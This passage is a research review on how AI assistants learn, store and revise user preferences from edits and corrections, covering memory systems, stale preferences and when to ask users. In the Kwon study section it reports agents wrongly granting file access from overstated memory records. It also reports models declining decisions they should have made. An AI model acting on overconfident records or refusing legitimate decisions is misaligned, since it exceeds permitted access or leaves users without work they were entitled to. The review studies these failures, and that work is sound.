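A score for preferred length can't show whether the user changed their mind in March or alternates between two kinds of email. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) uses the term "preference flattening" for memory systems that give long-held habits and one-off mentions equal weight. It proposes attaching dated evidence and a stability score to every item in a user's profile. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends keeping versions of what a creator wants, with separate labels for stable preferences, commitments to one project and provisional choices.

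In a test with simulated users, Li, Paranjape and their co-workers found that an explicit statement that a preference has changed can help a great deal. Each user has six months of conversations with an assistant. At some point a life event changes what the user wants, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. The model must choose, from five replies, the one that suits the user's current preference. One of the other replies usually fits the old preference.

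All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated reply more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong options. Two newer models were given only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

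However, the models couldn't reliably write that sentence themselves. When they were told to take notes on the same conversations, including any changed preferences, and then answered from those notes, their scores fell to 21.5% and 42%. The absolute scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had got wrong without the history. Favouring recent evidence didn't help either. When five models in the main test received only the ten latest turns, all did worse on changed preferences.

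*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write memory records with four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The status can be active, superseded (a newer preference has replaced it) or retracted (the user has asked the assistant to stop using it). The record of an order for oat milk might have the scope "this delivery only". A retracted taste for spicy food stays on record but should no longer affect the choice of restaurant. The model rewrites the records from the raw history whenever the history or the request changes, so an early misreading doesn't become permanent.

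HabitusMem was tested on 5,000 questions about simulated users whose preferences change over long conversations. With one answering model, it scored 53.7%, compared with 48.9% for the best of five other compact memories and 56.9% for the full history. Most of its gain over the other compact memories came from training the writer to select what matters for the current request. The extra fields added only one to two points over plain notes from a writer trained on the same examples.

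A small set of constructed cases shows more directly what the status field can do. There were ten cases of each kind, and two models answered from the records:

- When a newer preference had replaced an old one, each model answered nine of the ten questions correctly.
- When the user had withdrawn a preference without replacing it, the models answered only one and two questions correctly, although the records marked the withdrawal in all ten cases.
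- When a preference applied only in a partner's company and the user was alone, one model answered all ten correctly and the other only two.

A plausible reason for the poor results with withdrawn preferences is that a superseded record comes with a new preference to follow, while a retracted one only mentions something to avoid. Deleting the retracted record would keep it from influencing the model, but Lu and colleagues argue that the model needs it to recognize the withdrawn preference when it appears in different wording. Their evidence comes from conversations and logs of app use, and they have not tested the method on writing emails. Edits made without explanation would be harder to label, because a user who lengthens a draft doesn't say whether the old preference is superseded or only suspended.

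*TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each change of preference as a record of the old preference, the new one, the type of change, the reason for it and the date the new preference took effect. The system treats a message as a possible change when it concerns a familiar topic but introduces new people, things or constraints. It collects several such messages before a language model compares them with older facts and decides whether anything has changed. When the user later asks a question, the system retrieves relevant facts and follows the recorded changes linked to them.

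On 2,161 questions about long simulated conversations, this method answered 64.7% correctly with the larger of two models, compared with 61.6% for the next-best memory system. Removing the records of change lowered its accuracy in every setting. But it had no clear advantage on questions about the user's latest preference. With the larger model, it scored 69.2% on these and the best alternative scored 70.5%. With the smaller model, it led by 0.2 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from other tasks, such as applying a preference to a new situation.

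Waiting for several messages keeps a system from mistaking an isolated exception for a change of mind, but it also makes the system slower to follow real changes. People in conversation often say why they changed their minds, but a silent edit comes with no explanation, so a model that has to fill in the "reason" field may invent one.

*Promptile* (2026) learns from edits to prompts, not drafts. It saves reusable pieces of a user's earlier prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises them. If the user repeatedly rewrites one kind of preference, the system treats this as a change of mind and keeps the new version for similar contexts. If the user often removes a piece in a particular situation, the system treats this as an exception and suggests the piece less often in that situation.

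### Remembering and updating pull against each other

A system can fail by forgetting a preference that still holds or by missing one that has changed. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures separately. It generated 15 months of activity in 16 apps for each of ten simulated users, whose circumstances, habits and preferences changed with the seasons and life events. Every three months, it tested what information five memory systems held about each user.

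No system was best at both remembering unchanged habits and detecting changed preferences. One of them, A-Mem, links each new occurrence of a habit to its earlier notes. At the last test it scored higher on unchanged habits than any other system, and higher than it had at first. But it also merges new information into existing notes, and its score on preferences that had just changed fell from 89% at the second test, when changes first appeared, to 39% at the last. The scores of two systems that add new information as separate entries fell much less, from 88% to 63% and from 85% to 59%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to merging, which they say makes old and new information harder to tell apart, but they did not test this by changing only that part of a system.

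Merging can also make a system miss a preference that a user expresses only once. One simulated user said in a single email that they liked in-depth technical papers and webinars. A system that repeatedly condenses its memories answered correctly in the first three tests. By the fourth, it had accumulated so many records about workshops and cooking that it no longer retrieved the email. In the last test, it described the user as preferring hands-on learning.

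These results come from app logs of simulated users, and a language model graded the answers, so the percentages may not apply to drafting. But the same problem would arise with any assistant that merges each edit into one running description. After a hundred short emails, a single edit that marks a real change has little influence on that description. CIPHER stores its descriptions separately, but it searches them by similarity of context and ignores their age, so an old description may still be the closest match after the user has changed their mind.

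### How "for now" disappears from memory

Users sometimes indicate that a fact or preference is temporary, but the system may drop that wording from its notes. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave language models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida", and asked them to write notes for later use. The first wording suggests that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, three models changed the "am working" kind of statement to a plain "works" and left its partner unchanged, and they never did the reverse.

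More explicit wording can disappear too. The widely used memory system mem0 removed "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104 of 128. It usually left a date, from which a later model can infer how old the fact is but not that the user expected it to change. Asking models to preserve tense in their notes helped some and made others worse.

The loss can affect what an assistant does next. In one test, a model received a note and a request, and could either act on the note or check with the user first. GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of the notes that used "works" and 40% of those that used "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and Kimi K2.6 showed the opposite. For GLM-5.2, the difference nearly disappeared when another model wrote the notes as free text, but returned when those notes also contained the user's own words.

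All of this evidence comes from statements in conversation. An edit has no tense and rarely comes with a phrase like "this time" or "from now on". A drafting system can still lose the same information if it summarizes one long email as "prefers detailed emails". Storing the occasion with the edit, as in "added three paragraphs of background for a new colleague on 3 May", helps prevent this.

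## What happens when a guess is stored as a fact?

A system can leave its uncertainty out of a stored note as easily as it can leave out the words "for now". After the user deletes the greeting from the email about the meeting, a lasting preference and a colleagues-only preference are equally probable, at 0.43 each. If the system saves "The user prefers emails without a greeting", it records only the lasting preference, and the note doesn't show that this was a guess from a single edit.

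### How a guess confirms itself

A guess can harden into a fact in four steps:

1. A language model explains one edit in a sentence that sounds certain.
2. The system saves the sentence without the edit behind it.
3. The sentence shapes the next draft.
4. The user corrects other things in that draft but leaves the effect of the guess in place, and the system counts this as confirmation.

CIPHER, the algorithm of Gao and colleagues, can end up treating a guess about a user's preference as a fact. It saves the preference it infers from an edit without the draft or the revised text, and its drafting prompt includes the instruction that the preference "must be used". It also saves the preference again whenever the user changes little, so it may later merge five descriptions that all come from one edit.

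The user can keep this loop going even while editing heavily. In an example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, a draft summary about hot dogs used a wrongly inferred question-and-answer format, with four questions such as "Where did hot dogs originate?" The simulated user changed the "dish made of a sausage" to a "yummy snack" and simplified the rest for young children, but kept all four questions in order.

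A system's method determines what it would learn from this revision. If it stores revised texts as examples, it will copy the format. The rolling list that Gröner and Chiou tested merges new preferences into the old ones, so the mistaken entry would probably stay on it. PROSE's check against the user's other texts would give the format a high score if this revised text were among them. CIPHER would do somewhat better, because it infers preferences from the change between the two texts, and the format didn't change. Its new description might mention only childlike language, but the old one would still be in memory.

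The format's survival is weak evidence that the user wants it, because removing it would mean restructuring the whole text. To use invented numbers, suppose the system starts with a 0.4 probability that the user wants questions and answers. A user who wants them keeps them with probability 0.95, and one who doesn't keeps them anyway with probability 0.7. After one such revision the system's probability should rise only to 0.48, and after two to 0.55. A system that ignores the draft's influence might assume that a user without the preference would produce this format with probability only 0.1. It would then reach 0.86 after one revision and 0.98 after two.

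The hot dog example is made up, but real people also leave much of a draft unchanged. The people Baumler and colleagues studied kept many words they hardly ever used themselves. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Edits in the first study were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected, so they analysed whether people edited at all instead of how much. Some of these writers may have liked the paragraph, but an unedited text doesn't distinguish them from those who went along with it.

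### Explaining more than the evidence supports

Models readily add details about a user that nobody gave them. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) introduced MirageBench to test this in *The Personalization Mirage*. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, such as "I work as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle." The models then carried out six tasks for each user, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by how well the three facts supported them.

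Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond the evidence. These claims either relied on a stereotype, such as a modern apartment for a software engineer, or had no basis in the facts. The rate was 27% for gifts and 58% for homes. A human annotator checked 400 claims for whether they went beyond the evidence, and agreed with the judge model on 95% of them.

Some tasks practically required invention, since no model could describe a home from facts about work and hobbies. The judge also counted details that the request implied, for example that someone asking for a weekend itinerary was planning a trip. When the models instead had to list their inferences and give reasons, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% incorrect. An inference can be unsupported without being incorrect, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable.

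MirageBench contains no edits, and most of its claims concern people's lives rather than their writing. Explaining an edit is more like listing inferences than describing someone's home, so the error rate for edits could be well below 35%. It could also be higher, because the models in MirageBench started from clear statements, while a model interpreting an edit has to guess what the user meant before it can infer anything else. A prompt that requires the model to name the changed words behind each inferred preference would at least expose unsupported guesses, like the dislike of imagery that Gröner and Chiou's system inferred from a draft that contained no imagery.

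### What gets into memory

Whether a model saves a claim seems to depend more on how firmly it is worded than on how often it comes up. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which let a model write notes for later use. In each task, a scripted user makes a questionable claim during a five-message chat. The agent then answers three neutral questions in a new chat, with only its notes from the first. For example, one user claims that decluttering erases personal history and later asks for the introduction to a decluttering guide for clients.

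The researchers phrased each claim in four ways. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims phrased as personal opinions, 57% of those phrased as procedures and 74% of those phrased as notes signed by the user. OpenClaw saved 7% of opinions and 77% of procedures. It made little difference whether the user stated the claim all at once or spread it over several messages. Across four ways of delivering the claims, Hermes-Agent saved 47% to 49% of them and OpenClaw saved 28% to 34%.

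A silent edit comes without words, so the model that interprets it has to supply them. If the model explains a deleted greeting as "The user always omits greetings", that firm wording makes an agent likely to save the guess. The result on repetition is harder to apply to edits. Mao and colleagues tested a claim spread over five messages, but not the same edit made every week for two months, which is very different. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a model will track how much evidence has built up. Ordinary software can count the supporting edits and the contexts they came from.

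In 38.8% of the runs, the saved notes also gave the user's claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning an opinion into part of the user's background. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that after a chat about something like organizing a garage, four of five models stored the user's passing remark as a trait in at least 99% of their notes, and the fifth did so in 78%. But the remark clearly changed later answers for only one model, compared with the same chat without the remark.

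Commercial memory software can also remove doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two products, mem0 and LangMem, messages about a fictional employee called Alice. A message about a broken coffee machine mentioned in passing that "Alice made admin last Friday", which became "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". Both products turned all five versions of the message into firm records. The messages were casual rather than doubtful, though Kwon describes them as hedged. Results from a third product, Zep, are better evidence of what happens to real doubt. Zep stored 11 of 12 "rumor has it" claims as plain facts, but did so with none of the 12 claims containing "probably".

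### How models use what they have stored

Kwon then tested how the wording of a stored claim affects decisions. An agent had to grant or deny Alice's requests for access to files, or pass the decision on if it couldn't tell. The agent's memory contained the claim that she was an administrator, although she was only allowed to view files. The table shows the share of requests that the agent wrongly granted. A value of 0.81 means that it granted every request an administrator could make.

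| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Reportedly" an admin | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| "Probably" an admin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Wording doubt into the claim itself worked, except with "reportedly", which most models treated like a plain fact. An "unverified" label beside a firmly worded record was much less reliable. With records from mem0, the label reduced the rate of wrong grants from 0.72 to between 0.28 and 0.52, and in another test it had no effect on two of the five models. When the memory was correct, the label led Claude Haiku to decline to make 74% of the decisions it should have made. When explicitly instructed not to trust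 the memory, every model declined to make any decision.

Checking a second source worked far better. When Kwon let three of the models check an identity directory, they made the right decision every time. However, the directory was always correct, and the prompt called it authoritative. A drafting system has no comparable record of a user's taste in greetings. The closest equivalents are edits from a different context and texts the user wrote without a draft, and both need interpretation. Unlike an access control system, a drafting system also can't pass every uncertain choice on to someone else, because it has to either put a greeting in the email or leave it out.

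In the study by Mao and colleagues, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Agents that readily accept a claim may also be more likely to save it, so saving it may not explain the whole gap. But the gap was still 28.4 points among runs of the same task. Newer models relied on the claims much less. With Hermes-Agent, the average failure rate was 15% for GPT-6 Sol and 71% for GPT-5.5. Even among the newest models, the rate was 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one.

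These percentages count reliance on a saved claim as a failure because the claims were questionable. In a drafting system, the same behaviour would often be correct, because a user who dislikes stock greetings wants the system to rely on that preference. The results for questions from a different domain are more worrying. Agents relied on a claim in 43.4% of those runs when they had saved it, compared with 17.8% when they hadn't. This resembles carrying a preference from emails to colleagues into letters to clients.

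### Why contrary evidence often has no effect

A mistaken record would do less harm if models removed it in response to later evidence. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which models updated profiles of two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their entries per round. The prompt discouraged deletion unless a new message directly contradicted an entry, so growth was expected. But the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of a contradiction. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

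Memory software can handle a correction when the user states it. When a message in the same session said that Alice had lost her administrator role, mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and Kwon's agent made no wrong grants. When she lost the role without anyone mentioning it, the old record remained and the agent wrongly granted 69% to 75% of requests. A contrary edit falls between these cases, because a user who puts a greeting back gives evidence against the stored preference without saying that it was wrong.

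A correction also has to change the stored record. Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3, and measured how often it still relied on a claim when answering new questions in the same domain. With Hermes-Agent, this rate fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation. It fell to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. An edit that only adds another item to the history, as in CIPHER, is more like taking a claim back in conversation, because the old description stays unchanged.

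### Keeping the evidence with the guess

A safer record of the deleted greeting would contain more than one sentence:

- **Current guess:** the user may not want stock greetings in emails to this colleague.
- **Rival explanation:** the user may not want them in any text.
- **Evidence:** the draft, the revised text and the occasion, along with any later edits for or against each explanation.
- **Influence on the draft:** the stored preferences that the system used when writing it.

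The last item is needed to break the loop. If the system can trace the questions in the hot dog summary to its own guess, it can give little weight to the fact that the user left them in.

*MemDoctor* (2026) provides some support for keeping the original evidence. It introduced errors into the records of memory systems and found that these rarely changed an answer when other records or images still held the correct fact, but often did when the altered records were the only evidence. Keeping the evidence isn't enough by itself, however. When Kwon also tested a store that kept each message about Alice word for word, Claude Sonnet made no wrong grants, but the other four models made as many as before. A drafting system therefore has to reread the old edits whenever it reconsiders a guess, and can't rely on the drafting model to detect how weak that evidence is.

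None of the three main studies tested rival explanations. But if the record omits the possibility that the user drops greetings only with colleagues, a greeting the user keeps in a formal letter would look like just an exception to "no greetings anywhere".

Kwon's results favour recording uncertainty by wording the claim tentatively, rather than by adding a confidence label to a firm claim. An instruction to preserve the user's doubt when saving memories cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 0.45 to 0.10, and firm statements stayed firm. But some edit-learning prompts encourage firmness instead. CIPHER's prompt requires the model to use the preference, and PROSE's prompt for refining preferences includes "Do not qualify, dilute, or soften existing preferences."

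Instead of relying on wording, software can calculate a probability from the edits and withhold any preference that falls below the threshold. Models' own estimates are a poor substitute for this calculation. In MirageBench, Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as going too far, while the judge put the figure at 49%. Most models could still identify their worst answers fairly well, so their estimates may help rank guesses even if they can't be used as probabilities.

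One result from Mao and colleagues seems to favour a blanket warning. Telling MiniMax-M3 to treat every note as unverified reduced its reliance on saved claims to 27.8%, the lowest of any correction they compared. This may differ from Kwon's results because MiniMax-M3 could answer from general knowledge, while Kwon's access agent had only its memory. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how many useful preferences the warning suppressed. In ProcessPrefBench, an instruction to apply preferences only when relevant removed one model's entire gain from having them.

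Edits that contradict a guess deserve more weight than passages the user leaves alone. In the hot dog example, a user who wants questions and answers removes them with probability 0.05, and one who doesn't removes them with probability 0.3. Removing them lowers the probability that the user wants them from 0.4 to 0.1, while leaving them in raises it only to 0.48.

The system can learn even more by occasionally not applying a preference it is unsure of. Suppose it writes the next summary in ordinary paragraphs. A user who wants questions and answers adds them with probability 0.6, and one who doesn't adds them with probability 0.02. If the user adds them, the probability that the user wants the format rises from 0.4 to 0.95, and if not, it falls to 0.21. But a user who does want the format will sometimes have to restructure a whole summary by hand.

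## When should the system ask instead of guessing?

The system can ask the user about an uncertain preference instead of testing it by leaving it out of one draft. Answering takes a few seconds of reading and a click, and can provide the same evidence, but the question also interrupts people who may have more important things to do.

### What an answer is worth

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a general rule for an agent that can either ask or act. Let b be the agent's current beliefs, V(b) the expected value of the best action under those beliefs, and b_y the beliefs after answer y. A question with cost c then has a net value of

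Σ_y P(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or none if no value is positive.

In the earlier example, wrongly leaving out a greeting has a loss of 3, and leaving in an unwanted one has a loss of 1. After the first deletion, the probability of the lasting preference is 0.43, so in texts to anyone but close colleagues the best guess is to keep the greeting, with an expected loss of 0.43 per draft. A fully reliable answer removes that loss, so asking is worthwhile if it causes a loss smaller than 0.43 times the number of later drafts the answer will affect. If answering is as much trouble as deleting five greetings, the loss from asking is 5, and the answer has to affect at least 12 drafts.

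That number should include only the drafts written before the user's ordinary edits would have answered the question. If the user is about to write several formal letters, their edits will soon provide most of the answer.

Asking is most valuable when the probability is close to the threshold of 0.75, because the system's best guess has the highest expected loss there. At the threshold, the answer is worth 0.75 per draft. At 0.83, after the deletion in the formal letter, it is still worth 0.52, more than after the first deletion, because the system is now risking the worse mistake. At 0.96, the value falls to about 0.1.

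Unreliable answers are worth much less. If the user's answer is right 90% of the time, it is worth 0.21 per draft after the first deletion, half the value of a perfect answer. If it is right 80% of the time, it is worth nothing, because a "yes" would raise the probability from 0.43 to exactly 0.75, which still gives the system no reason to change what it does.

### Whether, where and for how long

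The system could ask whether the user meant the deletion, where it should apply, or how long it should last. To compare these questions, suppose half of the next 20 drafts with a stock greeting go to close colleagues and half go to other people. With colleagues, a missing greeting is no worse than an unwanted one. The three explanations still have probabilities of 0.43 (lasting), 0.43 (colleagues only) and 0.14 (noise).

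| Question, if the answer is reliable | Value per draft to a colleague | Value per draft to others | Value over 20 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you mean to remove the greeting? | 0.14 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Should formal letters omit it too? | 0 | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| Omit it everywhere, only with colleagues, or just this once? | 0.14 | 0.43 | 5.7 |

The question about taste is worth so little because the system can already predict the answer fairly well. Even a "yes" leaves the probability of a lasting preference at only 0.5, so the system would keep greeting clients. The question about scope distinguishes the two explanations that repeated emails to the colleague can never separate. The third question covers both taste and scope and takes hardly any longer to answer.

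A question can also be useful because it leads to a better second question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes this point from earlier work on eliciting preferences. For example, asking "Did you mean to remove the greeting?" does little to help the system write letters to clients, but a "yes" makes it more worthwhile to ask about clients next.

Asking whether a change in preference will last is often less urgent. When a user who normally shortens drafts lengthens one, the calculation for shifting preferences gives a 0.30 chance that the preference has really changed. The next edit or two will usually show whether it has. "Just this once" is still a useful option to offer, since it keeps the system from storing an exception as a lasting preference.

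Rare preferences are different because edits accumulate too slowly to settle the doubt. In the condolence note example, one deletion leaves a 14% chance that the user wants the cheerful closing line. If a mistake in either direction is 20 times as bad as an unwanted greeting, the expected harm from guessing is equivalent to about 2.9 unwanted greetings per note. Over two notes, that exceeds the trouble of answering a question that is as bothersome as deleting five greetings.

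### What a question costs

The system should not ask the user questions it can answer itself. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget for interruptions and penalizes such questions further. Asking for a shopper's unstated size can be valuable, but the agent can read a price from the product page. Similarly, if the address book shows whether the recipient is a client, an email assistant should look that up and ask only about the user's preference.

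When the system asks can matter more than how it words the question. According to studies reviewed in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and longer during more complex work. If deleting a greeting takes three seconds, a ten-minute interruption takes as much time as 200 deletions, and the answer would have to affect about 470 drafts to make up for it. Few emails demand that much concentration, but an interruption can easily take more time than the edits it saves.

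In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers felt more productive but also more disrupted when assistants offered help unprompted. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers who used such an assistant for a week thought the timing was good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment. An email assistant could therefore show its question beside the text once the user has finished revising, while they still remember why they made the edit. It can write the next draft with the greeting before the user answers.

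Questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one answer about the lock respected the user's wish to install it personally but gave a two-week delivery time when the deadline was one week.

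People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied than the other group, but spent less time reviewing each of its answers (55 seconds on average against 81). They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, while the other group accepted 39%. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%), so some of their extra confidence was justified. Of those who had answered questions, 60% accepted an answer with a fault in something the assistant had asked about, and 43% accepted one with a fault elsewhere.

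For a drafting system, this means that an unedited opening is weaker evidence of approval after the system has asked about greetings than before, because the user may assume the system now gets greetings right and stop checking. Zheng and colleagues studied questions asked before an answer, not after an edit. They also tailored the answers to what people had said, so the effect of the questions alone is uncertain.

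### How well people can answer

After an edit, a system could ask the user, "Why did you change this?" No published study seems to have tested this question on individual edits and measured whether the answers improved later drafts. The nearest evidence comes from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, in which writers chose between the edited AI paragraph and their own text. Those with a clear preference gave a reason, but it was about the whole paragraph, not any particular edit.

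Research on judgment suggests caution about the reasons people give for their edits. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews work showing that people often explain their choices with plausible theories about what should have mattered. These explanations are reliable only when the real influence is obvious. Someone can probably say why they deleted a greeting, but may find it harder to say why a paragraph felt too cold.

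Chen and colleagues also compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who gave high priority to an attribute such as factuality did not favour responses that scored higher on a text measure of it, but they did favour models that other people perceived as factual. Specific requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in other conversations. So "Should emails like this stay under 50 words?" is probably a better question than "Do you value concise writing?"

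People also find it hard to write instructions that cover future cases. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. An AI predicted 74% of people's later choices from their earlier ones and 71% from their instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote from the same information did about as well as the full set of choices, so people's instructions did worse because of how people expressed their preferences, not because of the limits of language.

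This favours learning from behaviour, but a choice between two lotteries is much easier to interpret than an edit, because the alternatives are explicit and the person can't change several things at once. Participants also differed widely around the averages. About half communicated better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and a quarter equally well through both. When Ellis and Huang let participants decide which AI should act for them, the participants picked the better one no more often than chance.

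People seem able to say when a preference applies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended descriptions and found that people often distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. But it found that they meant different things by the same word, such as "truthfulness". A system can reduce this problem by showing examples, such as a letter with and without the greeting.

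### Learning from a correction in words

Sometimes the user supplies the explanation without a question. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, turn a spoken or typed correction to a coding agent into a rule for later tasks. If a user says, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping", the system handles the correction in these steps:

1. A language model decides whether the message might contain something worth learning.
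2. It reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what remains acceptable, and supports this reading with exact quotations from the user.
3. It compares the result with the existing rules, then adds, revises or replaces a rule. Each rule records its scope, conditions and exceptions.
4. Where possible, it writes a check for the rule and tests that check on examples before using it.
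5. In later tasks, the system selects the rules that apply, gives them to the agent, and requests a revision if the agent's work fails a check.

The third step depends on the user's words. If the user has asked for concise answers, "be detailed this time" leaves the stored rule unchanged, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. If the system can't determine the scope of a correction, it creates no active rule. This would be a good time to ask, because the system already has evidence of what the user wants and only needs to learn when they want it.

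Zhou and colleagues first tested how much remembering a correction helps by itself. They used two months of one user's work with coding agents to build 19 tasks with 29 checks of the user's preferences, and ran six models on them. The models satisfied 31.6% of the checks without any rules and 42.5% with mem0, the memory software described earlier. They satisfied 55.0% with all the rules in the instructions as plain text, and 54.0% with only the relevant ones. With scoped rules and checks on the agent's work, they satisfied 70.1%.

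They then tested the full system with three simulated users, who corrected the agents only during an initial learning phase. ClawArena tests agents as the available information changes, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning travel. The table shows the percentage of later turns in which an agent violated a preference, so lower is better. PGMem was the strongest competing memory system.

| Method | ClawArena: GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | MemoryArena: GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
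|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 |
| mem0 | 83.1 | 93.0 | 96.1 | 53.6 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
| PGMem | 73.6 | 81.5 | 88.1 | 36.5 | 15.6 | 32.7 |
| TellOnce's rules as plain text | 54.6 | 58.7 | 86.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| Full TellOnce | 34.7 | 39.2 | 68.8 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 14.5 |

On MemoryArena, nearly all the benefit came from turning corrections into clear rules, since the rules worked almost as well when given as plain text. On ClawArena, checking the agent's work and asking for revisions reduced violations by another 15 to 16 points. Selecting the relevant rules contributed at most 5 points in any test. The agents' task scores barely changed.

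These users explained in words what was wrong, and their profiles contained definite preferences with definite conditions. If a user silently deleted something, TellOnce would have nothing to quote as support for a rule. An email assistant could get the few words it needs by asking after the edit when the change should apply, then handle the answer as TellOnce does.

*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei, sorts corrections by how long they should last. It looks for them in ordinary conversation, where the user may not be thinking about the agent's memory. It stores long-term corrections as general preferences, and scenario-specific ones with the conditions under which they apply. It doesn't store corrections that concern only the current task, but can use them to remove a one-off request that it stored by mistake. The sorting is sensible, but the system's benchmark scores are for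 answering questions from memory and don't measure how often it sorts corrections correctly.

### Asking before using a preference again

A system can also learn silently and ask only when it is about to use what it has learned. CineAssist, the video-editing system in *Designing with Cinematic Language*, does not treat a preference as stable after a single observation. A new preference starts as "observed". It becomes "tentative" when it recurs and "corroborated" after consistent choices in comparable contexts. Conflicting choices make it "contradicted" and eventually "retired". CineAssist suggests only corroborated preferences, and the user confirms or dismisses each one for the current task.

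Six experts used CineAssist for five tasks each. In a follow-up with six new images per expert, the system's learned preferences matched the experts' choices in 77.8% of cases. The experts compared only finished videos there, so the result doesn't show how much the confirmation step helped. One film professional valued that step because scenes in the same film can serve different purposes.

Confirmation suits video better than email greetings, because a wrong guess about a video can waste a whole round of generation. Once the probability that a greeting preference is lasting reaches 0.96, each draft's confirmation is worth only about a tenth of the trouble of deleting one greeting. A system that asked before every email would soon annoy the user more than the greeting did. It would do better to ask when it first applies the preference in a new kind of context, such as the first letter to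 a client.

### Preferences the user can read and edit

A list of inferred preferences lets users correct the system whenever it suits them, without interrupting them. People do use such lists when they are part of their work. *GhostWriter* (2024) describes a writing tool that maintains a description of the user's style. This description changed an average of 6.71 times per task. The system made 3.39 of these updates automatically, while participants edited the description directly 1.87 times and requested an update 1.45 times. However, these were short sessions with a new tool, and people may look at a settings page much less often.

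Direct editing also avoids the risk that the model fails to make a correction. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after the user had twice asked the agent to correct them. If a user deletes "no greeting" from a list themselves, ordinary software can guarantee that the entry is gone.

But users can approve an entry without foreseeing its effects. In *Remembered as Brief*, a stored preference such as "keep it brief" led models to omit information that users needed for decisions about health, money or safety. A user who reads "keep it brief" on a list will probably find it accurate and keep it. The list should therefore show where each preference applies and the edits that support it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), which studied a companion agent over time, recommends also letting users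 choose which memories the system reuses in which conversations.

### The case for staying silent, and its price

Silent inference requires no work beyond the edits people already make, and many are content to keep editing. When Baumler and colleagues asked their 81 participants how they would like to write when personal style matters, 58 chose to keep editing drafts from a model, 20 preferred to write without AI, and 3 would use the drafts unedited. Asking is rarely worth the trouble for a preference such as slightly shorter sentences, where a wrong guess does little harm and new evidence arrives every day.

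The drawback is that a system may fail to learn from a user's reactions, no matter how often the user repeats them. Li and colleagues measured this in *Why Bother Me Again?*, the benchmark on preferences about an assistant's behaviour. Each of its four simulated users had 99 sessions with an assistant over four months, and most preferences came up in three of those sessions. The users reacted only when the assistant got a setting wrong, and never named the one they wanted.

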